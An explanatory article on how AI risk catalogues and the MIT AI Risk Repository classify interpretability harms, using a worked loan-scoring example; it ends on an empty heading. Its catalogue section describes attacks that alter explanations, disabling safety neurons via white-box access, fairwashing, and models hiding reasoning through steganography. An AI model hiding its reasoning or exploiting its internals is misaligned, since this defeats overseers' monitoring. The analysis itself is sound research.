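# How AI risk taxonomies classify harms from interpretability and explainability

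## Explanations, interpretability and the language of risk

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people how an AI system works and why it produced a particular output. This research is needed because neural networks learn their rules from data instead of following rules that developers wrote. Developers can inspect every number inside a network and still not know why it turned down one loan application and accepted another. A good explanation lets an engineer find a fault or a customer contest a decision. Explanations can also do harm. A company can publish one that hides what its model does, and an attacker can use knowledge of a model's internals to disable its safeguards.

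A risk taxonomy sorts risks into defined categories, and coding means assigning a recorded risk or incident to one of them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Six of its entries describe risks under the heading of interpretability and explainability. The AI Risk Repository, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative presents in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, re-sorted into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Both use terms that authors often apply loosely, and a small numerical example helps to distinguish them.

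Suppose that a bank scores each loan applicant by the formula

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt − 10 × group

and refuses anyone whose score falls below 0. Income and debt are in thousands. Group is 1 for members of a group that discrimination law protects, and 0 for everyone else. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, and she belongs to the group. Her score is 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 15 and a group value of 0.3 (three applicants in ten are members), which gives an average score of 25 − 12 − 3 = 10. With the same income and debt but outside the group, the refused applicant would score 4 and get her loan.

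### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. In the loan case, the bank is transparent if it tells the applicant that an automated system scored her, which data the system used and who is responsible. It explains the system if it shows her the formula. It makes the result interpretable if she learns what a score of −6 means for a loan and why her score was so low.

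The division between how and why is not always clear. NIST recommends that organisations deal with risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most researchers would call an explanation. NIST's definitions have also changed. Its draft taxonomy of October 2021 (NIST, 2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability to whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. NIST is now revising its 2023 framework. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, treats interpretability as one part of transparency.

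Many authors use explainability and interpretability as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, cites papers that do and papers that don't, and traces the difference to the intuitions of separate disciplines, with no shared theory behind them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen people from industry and academia, seven of whom thought the two words interchangeable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports the same habit with transparency and understandability. This does little damage in conversation, but it does more when somebody must document evidence that a model works, compare methods across studies or tell a regulator what a claim about a model means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI for diagnosing disease from tissue, singles out these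 three situations.

The difference between how and why matters little for sorting harms, since an applicant who learns neither is equally stuck. Interpretability can therefore be defined to cover both, as the degree to which people can understand how a model works or what its output means. The word also names the research that seeks this understanding. Transparency is a separate concept, the availability of information about a system, its data, its developer's practices and its decisions. If the bank keeps its formula secret, the applicant knows nothing about a model she could understand in a minute. Even if a developer published all of a large language model's weights and its training data, nobody could say why the model gave a certain answer.

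Opacity is the lack of transparency or interpretability, whatever its cause, and it depends on the observer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes between models whose computations even their developers don't understand, models whose scientific basis is unknown to specialists in the subject, and models that make no common sense to lay users. The loan formula is clear to the bank's statistician but opaque to the applicant, so a claim that a system "is opaque" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

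### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, produced by a separate method or by the model itself. Some models hardly need one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish interpretable models, whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow, from post-hoc methods, which probe a model that lacks this property. The loan formula is a useful example because it is an interpretable model, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the truth, which is harder to do with a neural network.

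Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. For images, these numbers often appear as a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that counted most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods share one form, in which a base value plus one number per feature approximates the model's output. One of them, LIME, varies the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. The paper also introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg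 and Lee proved that no other attribution of this form meets three conditions together: the base value and the feature numbers add up to the actual output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more.

In the loan case, the expected score before the bank looks at any feature is the average, 10. An income of 40 lowers it to 5, a debt of 20 lowers it to 1, and group membership lowers it to −6. If the formula is linear and the features are independent, each feature changes the score by the same amount in any order, and its attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

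| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | −5 |
| Debt | −0.8 | 20 | 15 | −4 |
| Group | −10 | 1 | 0.3 | −7 |
| Score | | −6 | 10 | −16 |

The attributions sum to −16, the difference between her score and the average, and group membership has the largest share. (Lundberg and Lee print the formula's constant term as the base value for linear models, but the sum comes out right only with the average score.)

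The −7 compares the applicant with an average applicant, who counts as three tenths of a member, whereas membership itself lowers her score by 10 points. If every applicant belonged to the group, the average would be 1 and the attribution would be 0, although the formula would still deduct 10 points from each of them. The attribution also depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose that six in ten applicants with an income of 40 are members, and that debt is unrelated to both income and membership. Learning her income now lowers the expected score by 8 points, of which 5 come from the income itself and 3 from the higher chance that she is a member. If group comes last in the order, its attribution is then only −4. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) works out two treatments for linear models, an interventional one that ignores such correlations and an observational one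 that includes them. The bank's formula and its refusal are the same under both, but the share attributed to the protected attribute differs.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the internal components and computations that produce it. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons, and researchers look for the units or patterns of activity that represent a particular concept. They can then alter these and see whether the behaviour changes. In an example from Gipiškis and colleagues, a model has learned a false fact about health, and its provider can locate the representation responsible and modify it. If the bank had used a neural network, a researcher could look for a component that tracks group membership, perhaps even where the bank had left that feature out and the network had reconstructed it from others.

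A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it without a separate method to extract it. But it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. For example, a language model that has learned from the bank's past decisions and now judges the application itself might write that the applicant earns less than average and owes more, then refuse the application. Both statements would be true, but if group membership had affected the answer as it does in the formula, the reasoning would omit the largest factor.

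Research papers and everyday practice favour different kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based methods, which describe a model's internal states in terms of recognisable concepts, appeared in 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability in 19% and feature attribution in 18%, with some overlap. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The survey sample is small and probably leans towards people who like these tools. Still, it suggests that explanations in everyday use are more likely to be feature attributions than maps of a network's circuits, and that quite often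 nobody has checked whether they are faithful to the model.

### Risk, harm and risk source

In ordinary speech, a "risk" may be a danger, its cause or its probability. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, following the EU's AI Act. They define harm as a negative event or social development that causes loss or damage to people, property or the environment. A risk source, which some standards call a hazard, is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Risk sources come before harms in the causal chain.

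The weight of −10 on group membership is a risk source from the day the bank adopts the formula, before anyone has applied. It turns a grant into a refusal only for members who would score from 0 to just under 10 on income and debt alone. A member who would otherwise score 15 still gets the loan, though on unequal terms, and the bank would refuse a member who scores −3 on income and debt anyway. The size of the risk of wrongful refusal depends on how many members fall within that band and how much a refusal harms them.

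This weight can lead to several harms. The refused applicant suffers discrimination. She also loses money if she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or must first pay off 7.5 thousand of debt to raise her score to 0. And because the bank has to record her group to apply the weight, a leak of its files would reveal her group and violate her privacy. Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of harms in an appendix. It lists discrimination and privacy under rights-related harms and economic harm under societal harms, which are two of its main headings.

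Gipiškis and colleagues count as risk sources not only defects in the model but also what people do or fail to do, and inadequate risk management measures. Explanations are often such a measure. Suppose the bank's compliance officer examines attributions to look for discrimination, but her method is affected by correlations between features and credits income with part of the influence of group membership. She may then approve the formula, which will disadvantage every later applicant from the group. The discrimination still comes from the formula's weight on group membership, but the explanation has become a second risk source because it led her to approve that weight.

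Two people can therefore code the same case differently without either making a mistake, one recording the discrimination and the other the misleading explanation. Gipiškis and colleagues criticise the MIT repository because its domains do not cleanly separate cause from effect, listing system failures, which are causes, alongside categories of harm. They add that the repository's "risks" correspond to what they call "risk sources".

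### Harm from too little explanation and from explanations themselves

If the bank refuses the applicant without giving reasons, she cannot discover the −10 and has nothing to contest. The bank's own staff may not notice it either. This harm comes from too little explanation, and the obvious remedy is to explain more. The same concern underlies legal duties of transparency and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's category "lack of transparency or interpretability".

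Explanations can also cause harm, and most of the six catalogued entries concern such harms. NIST's *Measure*, a set of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, treats a lack of explainability as a risk. It also advises organisations to test their explanations for fidelity and for resistance to attack and manipulation, which implies that explanations can do harm too. A remedy for one harm can also enable another. NIST warns of a trade-off between interpretability and privacy, as in the loan case, where the table that reveals the discrimination to the applicant also reveals her group to anybody else who sees it. Research on model internals is similarly open to dual use, meaning that the same method or finding can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

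A false explanation belongs to both directions. The bank could tell the applicant that income accounted for −9 of the difference, debt for −7 and group for nothing. The numbers still sum to −16, so a check of the arithmetic would find no error. Researchers call presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair "fairwashing". The applicant knows no more about the real reason than if the bank had sent no explanation, and she may now spend years paying down debt because she believed the false one. Coders will file the case under missing transparency if they code what she lacks, or under manipulation if they code what the bank did.

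## Six catalogued risks and where the MIT repository files them

The bank's false explanation closely matches one of the six entries that Gipiškis and colleagues list under interpretability and explainability. The case also involves manipulation and a lack of transparency, but the MIT AI Risk Repository allows each record only one domain, and a coder seems to have filed this entry under discrimination because of its wording.

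### A catalogue written to be copied

Gipiškis and five co-authors wrote the catalogue at the AI Standards Lab to supply text for technical standards and codes of practice, especially those that implement the EU's AI Act. Each entry makes sense on its own, and the catalogue is in the public domain, so a standards committee can copy an entry into its own document and reword it without attribution.

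Each entry has a title and a short description, and is either a risk source or a risk management measure, meaning something that lowers risk. The descriptions explain what each source or measure is but leave regulators to decide when anyone must act on it. Safety engineers can also use the list as a checklist when looking for things that could go wrong with a model. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that the list is incomplete, and they do not claim that its entries are equally likely or severe.

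Interpretability is in the chapter on model evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do and how it fails. The chapter's introduction, also available on the *Model Evaluations* page of PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that reproduces MIT repository records, lists five groups: general evaluations, benchmarking (scoring a model on fixed tasks), red teaming (simulated attacks), auditing, and interpretability and explainability. The chapter therefore treats interpretability as a way of testing a model and an explanation as a test result. This suits the bank's compliance officer, who reads attributions to look for discrimination, better than it suits the refused applicant. None of the six entries describes the most obvious harm she can suffer, which is being refused without reasons.

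### The six entries

Gipiškis and colleagues list misunderstanding or overestimating the results and scope of interpretability techniques as a risk. Users may conclude that a technique is reliable because its explanation agrees with what they already believed. For instance, some techniques for image models highlight the edges of objects regardless of what the model computes. A heat map that traces the outline of a dog looks like evidence that the model has recognised the dog, but the technique could produce the same map for a model that had learned nothing.

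The catalogue includes a remedy, the randomisation test, in which an evaluator scrambles the model's parameters or its data and checks whether the explanation changes. Suppose the compliance officer replaces the bank's three weights with arbitrary values of 0.1 for income, 0.3 for debt and 2 for group. The refused applicant's correct attributions would change from −5, −4 and −7 to −1, 1.5 and 1.4. If a method still reported −5, −4 and −7, its explanation would not depend on the model, and the officer could learn nothing from it. A method can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test only shows that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

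Other explanations are wrong because someone has tampered with them. In an adversarial attack, an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to an input to mislead a system. Attackers usually try to change the output, but they can also add noise to an image, too faint for people to see, that changes the explanation to whatever they choose without changing the output. Someone who monitors only the model's outputs won't notice this. Gipiškis and colleagues add that these attacks are harder to spot because fewer people know about them.

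The entry on biases that explanations fail to reflect covers discrimination that goes undetected. Existing techniques can be too weak to detect a discriminatory bias, and manipulation methods can hide it from them. The resulting explanation omits a sensitive attribute such as race or gender and cites more acceptable ones instead, as the bank did when it blamed only income and debt.

Two entries concern the reasoning that language models write. The first is that a chain of thought may be inconsistent with the answer that follows it. For example, a model might write that an applicant can easily afford a loan, then refuse her. A reader can see that something is wrong there, but not with the second risk, encoded reasoning, because the model hides its intermediate steps in text that people cannot decode. This practice is called steganography. For example, a model could write "the file is complete"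 for members of a protected group and "the file is in order" for everyone else, then use that wording to decide.

Encoded reasoning can improve a model's performance, so Gipiškis and colleagues think it might emerge without being planned and become more pronounced in more capable models. They list paraphrasing as a measure against it. A second program rewrites the reasoning in different words before the model continues, which removes the original choice of words and the information hidden in it.

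The entry on misuse of interpretability techniques covers harm from techniques that work. A researcher who can find the neurons that encode a safety-related feature can also weaken them, or can censor certain information. The catalogue also lists much the same operation among its measures, in the example of the false health fact, so whether such an edit is a risk or a remedy depends on who makes it and why. Knowledge of a model's internals also helps attackers design adversarial inputs. Security researchers call this a white-box attack, in contrast to a black-box attack, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

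### A search aid, and a taxonomy in the appendix

Gipiškis and colleagues state that their headings are meant to help readers search and should not be used as a taxonomy. They put each item in a category that seemed reasonable, and they accept that some items belong in several. Attacks on explanations would fit just as well in the next chapter, on attacks and failure modes. Encoded reasoning could go with the entries on deception in the chapter on agency. Readers can choose their own taxonomy, and Appendix D gives one as an example.

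The example separates harms from their causes. Direct harms result from an AI system's outputs or actions and fall into four categories: system and operational harms (such as failures of critical infrastructure), content safety harms (such as hate speech), societal harms (such as manipulation), and legal and rights-related harms. Negative externalities are indirect harms, including the environmental damage from making and running hardware and the inequality that results when the developers of the best systems gain disproportionate power.

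Five dimensions describe the causes:

- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or partially intentional.
- **Entity:** a human, an AI or a combination of the two.
- **Failure dynamics:** an isolated failure, where the harm matches the fault, or a system failure, where it doesn't, or where components cause harm by interacting. The 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse, belongs to the second kind, because trading algorithms that each worked as intended helped to cause it together.
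- **Technical attributes:** something the AI is capable of, or something it does inadequately, for instance because of biased training data or poor resistance to attack.
- **Stage:** before or after deployment.

With this scheme, a coder could record the bank's refusals as discrimination in the list of harms and separately describe the false explanation as an intentional human act after deployment. The coder would not have to decide which of the two the case is really about. However, the list of harms does not include opacity, so a misleading explanation can only be recorded as a cause, and for some entries the resulting harm is unclear. For example, the description of encoded reasoning mentions no harm to anyone.

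Gipiškis and colleagues see no obvious best way to organise a long list of risk sources, and they consider the list's completeness more important than its organisation.

### How the MIT repository got its two taxonomies

Gipiškis and colleagues consider the repository the work most similar to their catalogue, and it now contains their entries. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it. They looked for documents that propose a classification of AI risks across several sectors, and excluded those limited to a single sector or a single category of risk. Their searches returned 17,288 articles. Software that learned from their decisions ranked the articles by likely relevance, and the team screened 7,945 before stopping. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts and readers of the website suggested further documents, and by March 2025 the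 team had added 22 of these, bringing the database to 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The catalogue must be one of these additions, since it cites the repository. The journal version of this preprint, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers the larger collection that the repository now holds.

Some of the collected frameworks classified risks by how, when or why they arise, while others listed particular hazards and harms. Because these two approaches did not fit together, Slattery and colleagues made two taxonomies, both by best-fit framework synthesis. They chose the most suitable existing framework, tried to sort the extracted risks with it, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories worked.

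The causal taxonomy began as a 2016 classification by Yampolskiy of the pathways to dangerous AI. He had asked whether a system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause is external (on purpose, by mistake or from the environment) or lies within the system itself. After three rounds of revision the team had three factors:

| Factor | Values | What the coder asks |
|---|---|---|
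| Entity | Human, AI, Other | Whose decision or action causes the risk? |
| Intent | Intentional, Unintentional, Other | Is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other | Does the risk occur before or after the AI is deployed? |

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 classification of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many extracted risks fit none of these areas, most often those involving failures of the system itself, attacks on its security, and competition or weak governance. The final version has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and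 environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Their subdomains have numbers such as 2.2 or 7.4.

Three team members did the coding. Each record was coded by one of them, who discussed it with the others where necessary. The coder had to follow the source's wording and not guess at its intended meaning. The coder chose "Other" if several values of a causal factor applied, and the most relevant domain if several domains applied.

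A record also had to fit the repository's definition of risk, which is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment of AI. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 of the 1,612 records for not fitting it. Another 135 gave too little information to be coded under the causal taxonomy, leaving 1,390 with causal codes.

### The codes

The codes in the following table come from PromptRiskDB and have not been confirmed against MIT's own database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends its own pages over third-party mirrors and says its data may change, so its current spreadsheet takes precedence wherever it differs from the table. The code for encoded reasoning has not been confirmed even in a secondhand source.

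| Entry in the catalogue | Domain code | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of interpretability techniques | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human | Intentional | Other |
| Misunderstanding or overestimating their results and scope | Excluded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Adversarial attacks on explanations | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human | Intentional | Other |
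| Biases not accurately reflected in explanations | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Other | Other | Other |
| Outputs inconsistent with chain of thought | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Encoded reasoning | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Only one of the five known records is in subdomain 7.4, which covers difficulties in understanding or explaining how AI systems reach decisions. Three of the four domain codes belong to parts of the taxonomy that the team added for risks that did not fit Weidinger's categories.

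The excluded record is PromptRiskDB's *Misunderstanding or overestimating the results and scope of interpretability techniques*. Its page gives no reason for the exclusion, and the only reason Slattery and colleagues mention is that an entry does not fit the definition of risk. The text on the page also stops before the heat map example, which is the most concrete part of the entry. "Model Evaluations", the record for the whole chapter, is also marked as excluded, which makes sense because a chapter heading is not a risk. Oddly, the heading has causal codes (Human, Other and Pre-deployment), while the interpretability entry has none.

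The timing codes do not look consistent either. PromptRiskDB lists the timing of *Model outputs inconsistent with chain-of-thought reasoning* as post-deployment, but the catalogue's description doesn't say when the inconsistency occurs. A model can contradict its own reasoning during a test before release, and the entry comes from a chapter about tests. The entry on misuse doesn't specify a time either, but its coder chose "Other". Perhaps the coder of the reasoning entry assumed that a model that answers questions is already in use. If so, the coder made an inference that the rules were meant to prevent.

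Under the rules, a coder who kept to the wording of the encoded reasoning entry would probably choose 7.4, because the entry says that people cannot interpret the model's intermediate steps. The entry attributes the behaviour to better performance and describes no conflicting goal or attempt to deceive. A coder who thought of a model hiding its plans might still prefer 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones) or 7.2 (dangerous capabilities), since both definitions mention deception.

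### Coding the entry on misuse

PromptRiskDB's *Misuse of interpretability techniques* reproduces the catalogue's description in full, so readers can reconstruct the coder's decisions. The description begins with the possibility that someone uses interpretability for harmful purposes, which qualifies as a risk because it is an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment of AI. The entity is Human because the person applying the technique causes the harm. That person deliberately weakens the safety neurons, so the intent is Intentional. An employee could do this before release, or anyone with a copy of the model's weights could do it afterwards. The description doesn't specify which, so the timing is Other.

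The domain is less obvious. The title contains "misuse", as does Slattery and colleagues' name for domain 4, "Malicious actors & misuse". Its three subdomains cover disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. (The preprint numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, and the website reverses them, so either number is ambiguous without the subdomain's name.) All three definitions open with "Using AI systems to", so in domain 4 the AI system is the tool and the victim is somebody else.

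The entry on misuse describes someone studying an AI system's internals to disable its safeguards or construct inputs that defeat it. Subdomain 2.2 covers exploitable vulnerabilities, with results that include "system manipulation causing unsafe outputs or behavior", a description that fits both weakened safety neurons and white-box attacks. A coder who asks whether the AI is the target or the tool will therefore choose 2.2, because the AI is the target here, even though the entry's title contains the word "misuse".

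The test is harder to apply when one act leads to another. If someone weakens a chatbot's safety neurons and then has it write malware, the chatbot is the target in the first step and the tool in the second. The first step therefore belongs in 2.2 and the second under cyberattacks in domain 4. The catalogue's description covers only the first step, so a coder who follows the wording has to file the risk under 2.2.

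The description also mentions censorship, which is harder to classify. If a government alters a model to withhold information about a protest and then offers it to the public, the government has manipulated an AI system, which suggests 2.2. But it is also using the system for automated censorship, which the definition of 4.1 includes, and if it owns the model, nobody has gained unauthorised access. Label 2.2 would therefore be a poor fit for this case. It is still the more relevant label for the record as a whole, because censorship takes up only half a sentence of the description and attacks take up most of the rest.

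Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy in the journal version as sorting risks by their effects, whereas their preprint uses the phrase "hazards and harms". The preprint's phrase better fits the placement of this record under 2.2, because a manipulated model is a hazard whose eventual effect could be anything from an offensive joke to a weapon.

### What one label per record loses

A single label leaves out more of the entry on hidden bias than of any other. Its description covers undetected discrimination, methods that conceal it and explanations that mislead. The coder filed it under discrimination, in 1.1, which is defensible because discrimination is the most serious harm in the bank's case. But a regulator who looks in 7.4 for ways explanations can fail will not find the entry there. Nor will a security team that looks in 2.2 for ways to manipulate explanations, although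 that subdomain includes attacks on explanations.

If coders could assign every applicable subdomain, hidden bias and attacks on explanations could reasonably be filed under 7.4 too, because each leaves people with a wrong account of the model's decision. The regulator would then find three of the five known records instead of one. Single labels also affect the statistics. In the preprint's data, 7.4 accounts for 3% of all risks and 2.2 for 7%. The 3% understates how much the literature says about faulty explanations, by an unknown amount.

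The causal codes lose information in a different way. PromptRiskDB's *Biases are not accurately reflected in explanations* has "Other" for all three factors, even though manipulation is normally a deliberate human act. This may be because the entry combines a claim about weak techniques, which doesn't require anyone to act, with a claim about concealing bias, which does. Under the rule for mixed cases, coders use "Other" for that combination. They also use it when a source doesn't specify the entity, intent or time, so readers can't tell from the code whether a record has two answers or none. By contrast, PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial attacks targeting explainable AI techniques* has the codes Human and Intentional, and its text describes only the deliberate case.

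Unlike a domain code, the label "Other" at least signals a complication. The record under 1.1 looks the same as one that concerns only discrimination. Appendix D of the catalogue partly avoids this problem by including the values "partially intentional" and "combination of humans and AI".

PromptRiskDB is an example of what can happen when other people build on such records. The site links risks to attack techniques and, through these, to suggested defences. The misuse record has 11 techniques and 12 defences, and the record on attacks has 3 techniques and 1 defence. Both records are in 2.2. The hidden bias record has no techniques or defences, although the second sentence of its description mentions manipulation methods. The site may or may not derive the links from the domain codes, but doing so would produce this pattern. More links are not always better. For example, the defences suggested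 for misuse of interpretability include deepfake detection, which has little to do with altered neurons.

Single labels are practical because each risk counts once and the domains' shares add up to the whole. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap and that many risks span several. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) report the same limitation for the initiative's collection of AI incidents, where each incident has one domain although many involve more. The Navigator, a website that connects the initiative's datasets, uses the domain taxonomy as its main entry point, so the label largely determines what visitors see when they browse. Visitors can also search all the datasets by keyword and meaning, and a search for "misleading explanations" has a fair chance of finding the entry on hidden bias, whichever subdomain its coder chose.

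## Lack of transparency as a harm

A regulator would probably classify the bank's unexplained refusal under subdomain 7.4 of the MIT repository, "Lack of transparency or interpretability". The MIT AI Risk Initiative defines it as "challenges in understanding or explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems". These challenges can lead to mistrust, make it hard to enforce standards or hold anyone accountable for harm, and prevent people from finding and correcting errors.

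The title of 7.4 covers more than its definition. A developer can withhold information that has little to do with how its model reaches a particular decision, such as where the training data came from. In practice, people file both problems under 7.4. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses MIT's definition to sort company statements. Its examples for 7.4 include a complaint that most developers don't disclose their training data, a remark by IBM that closed training data can make it impossible to attribute an output to its sources, and a warning from the bank PNC that machine learning models are often less interpretable than traditional statistics because their variables interact in complex ways. Developers could settle the complaint and much of IBM's worry by publishing their data, but that wouldn't solve the problem PNC describes.

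### The wording of other frameworks

IBM divides the subject among several entries of its AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of risks from AI models. *Unexplainable output risk for AI* (2025) describes the risk that explanations of a model's output may be "difficult, imprecise, or not possible to obtain". IBM attributes this risk to the complexity of deep learning and adds that inaccessible training data can limit which explanations are possible. A companion entry in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), "Lack of model transparency", concerns poor documentation of how developers designed, built and evaluated a model. IBM labels this entry non-technical, but it also mentions missing insight into the model's inner workings, so it overlaps with the entry on unexplainable output.

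The Chinese standards body TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as a toolbox, not hard law, that includes poor explainability among the risks inherent in the technology. According to the framework's text, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of explainability)*, deep learning's complex internal workings make its outputs unpredictable and untraceable, so people struggle to correct anomalies quickly or trace them for accountability. TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it keeps the overall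 structure and refines the classification of risks, so the 2024 wording on explainability may have changed.

An annex to ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk management from the international standards body ISO, lists lack of transparency and explainability as a source of risk. ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO (2025) calls a transparency taxonomy, classifies information rather than harms. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 12792*, teams use it to decide what to disclose about a model, its data or its governance, and to which groups.

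| Entry | What is missing | Who needs it | Stated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 7.4 | Understanding or explanation of decisions | Not specified | Mistrust, weak enforcement and accountability, uncorrected errors |
| IBM, unexplainable output | Explanations of outputs | Users, validators, auditors | Difficulty understanding and trusting the model; over-trust if an explanation is wrong |
| IBM, lack of model transparency | Documentation and insight into the model | People who assess, change or reuse the model | Harder risk assessment, modification and reuse |
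| TC260, version 1.0 | Predictable, traceable outputs | Not specified | Slow correction, no tracing for accountability |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information about the system | Stakeholders, by group | None, because it does not list harms |

None of these descriptions singles out the person the system makes a decision about. IBM's comes closest to naming the people who lack an explanation, but the users, validators and auditors it lists would not include the bank's customers.

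### Incomprehensible models, withheld information and unexplained decisions

Many later distinctions go back to the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who described three forms of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds an algorithm to protect a competitive advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third arises from machine learning itself. Even a skilled person with full access may be unable to follow how a model combines thousands of features, because the model's procedure doesn't correspond to steps of human reasoning. Burrell illustrates this with a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

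Burrell sorted opacity by its cause, which helps in choosing a remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy and education reduces technical illiteracy, but neither does much for a network that its own developers cannot follow. Someone classifying harms also needs to know what went wrong and for whom, so it is better to separate incomprehensible models, which nobody can follow; withheld information, which somebody has but does not share; and unexplained decisions, for which the affected person never gets the reasons.

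Each of these problems can occur without the others. If the bank keeps the formula of a comprehensible model secret, it withholds information. If it publishes the formula on its website but sends the applicant a refusal without reasons, it withholds nothing, but she may never find the page. She may also find it and be unable to apply the formula to her own case, which is what Burrell calls illiteracy.

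Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that behaves in the same way, and publishes everything about it. Nobody can follow the model, but the bank can still tell the applicant something useful. By changing one number at a time in her application, a clerk would find that she gets the loan if her debt is 7.5 thousand lower. This is accurate, she can act on it, and the clerk didn't have to understand the network to discover it. (It also leaves out the 10 points that she loses for belonging to her group, so a usable reason is not always the reason she would most want to know.)

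### The argument that opacity harms people

The argument from errors has three premises: models make mistakes, people can correct only the mistakes they find, and people find fewer mistakes in a system they cannot inspect. If all three hold, mistakes last longer in opaque systems and reach more people.

The third premise is the doubtful one. The bank's compliance officer could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for group membership. The refused applicant's figures would score −6 with membership and 4 without, so a single pair would show the 10-point difference, whether the model is a formula or a network. But the officer must have access to the model and suspect that group membership matters. An outsider has no access, and the applicant has only one result and nothing to compare it with.

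Testing can also reveal a problem that people don't know how to fix. IBM illustrates its entry with press coverage of models that predicted patients' race from medical images with high accuracy. Researchers could not explain how the models did this, since even disease and physical build were not strong predictors of race. A hospital that wanted to remove the racial information from its images would not know what to remove. More disclosure would not make this correction possible, because the obstacle is that people don't understand how the model works.

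The argument from accountability is that holding someone responsible for a harm requires linking it to something that person did, and that opacity breaks this link. TC260 makes this point about tracing anomalies to their origin. However, the bank refused the applicant, and a law can hold it responsible for the refusal whether or not anybody understands the model. The argument is stronger in a dispute between the bank and a supplier. If the bank bought its network, it may have to show that the fault lies in the supplier's training and not in its own customer data, and it can't do that without examining the network's internals or obtaining the supplier's records.

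The third ground is that lack of transparency can prevent people from exercising their rights. An applicant who is entitled to contest a discriminatory refusal can't do so without the bank's reasons. She can't run paired tests, and her problem is the same whether the bank used a formula or a neural network. This is the only ground that MIT, IBM and TC260 all leave out of their descriptions, although MIT's mention of accountability comes close.

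The argument is therefore stronger against withheld information and unexplained decisions than against incomprehensible models, but the entries mostly emphasize incomprehensible models.

### Two objections

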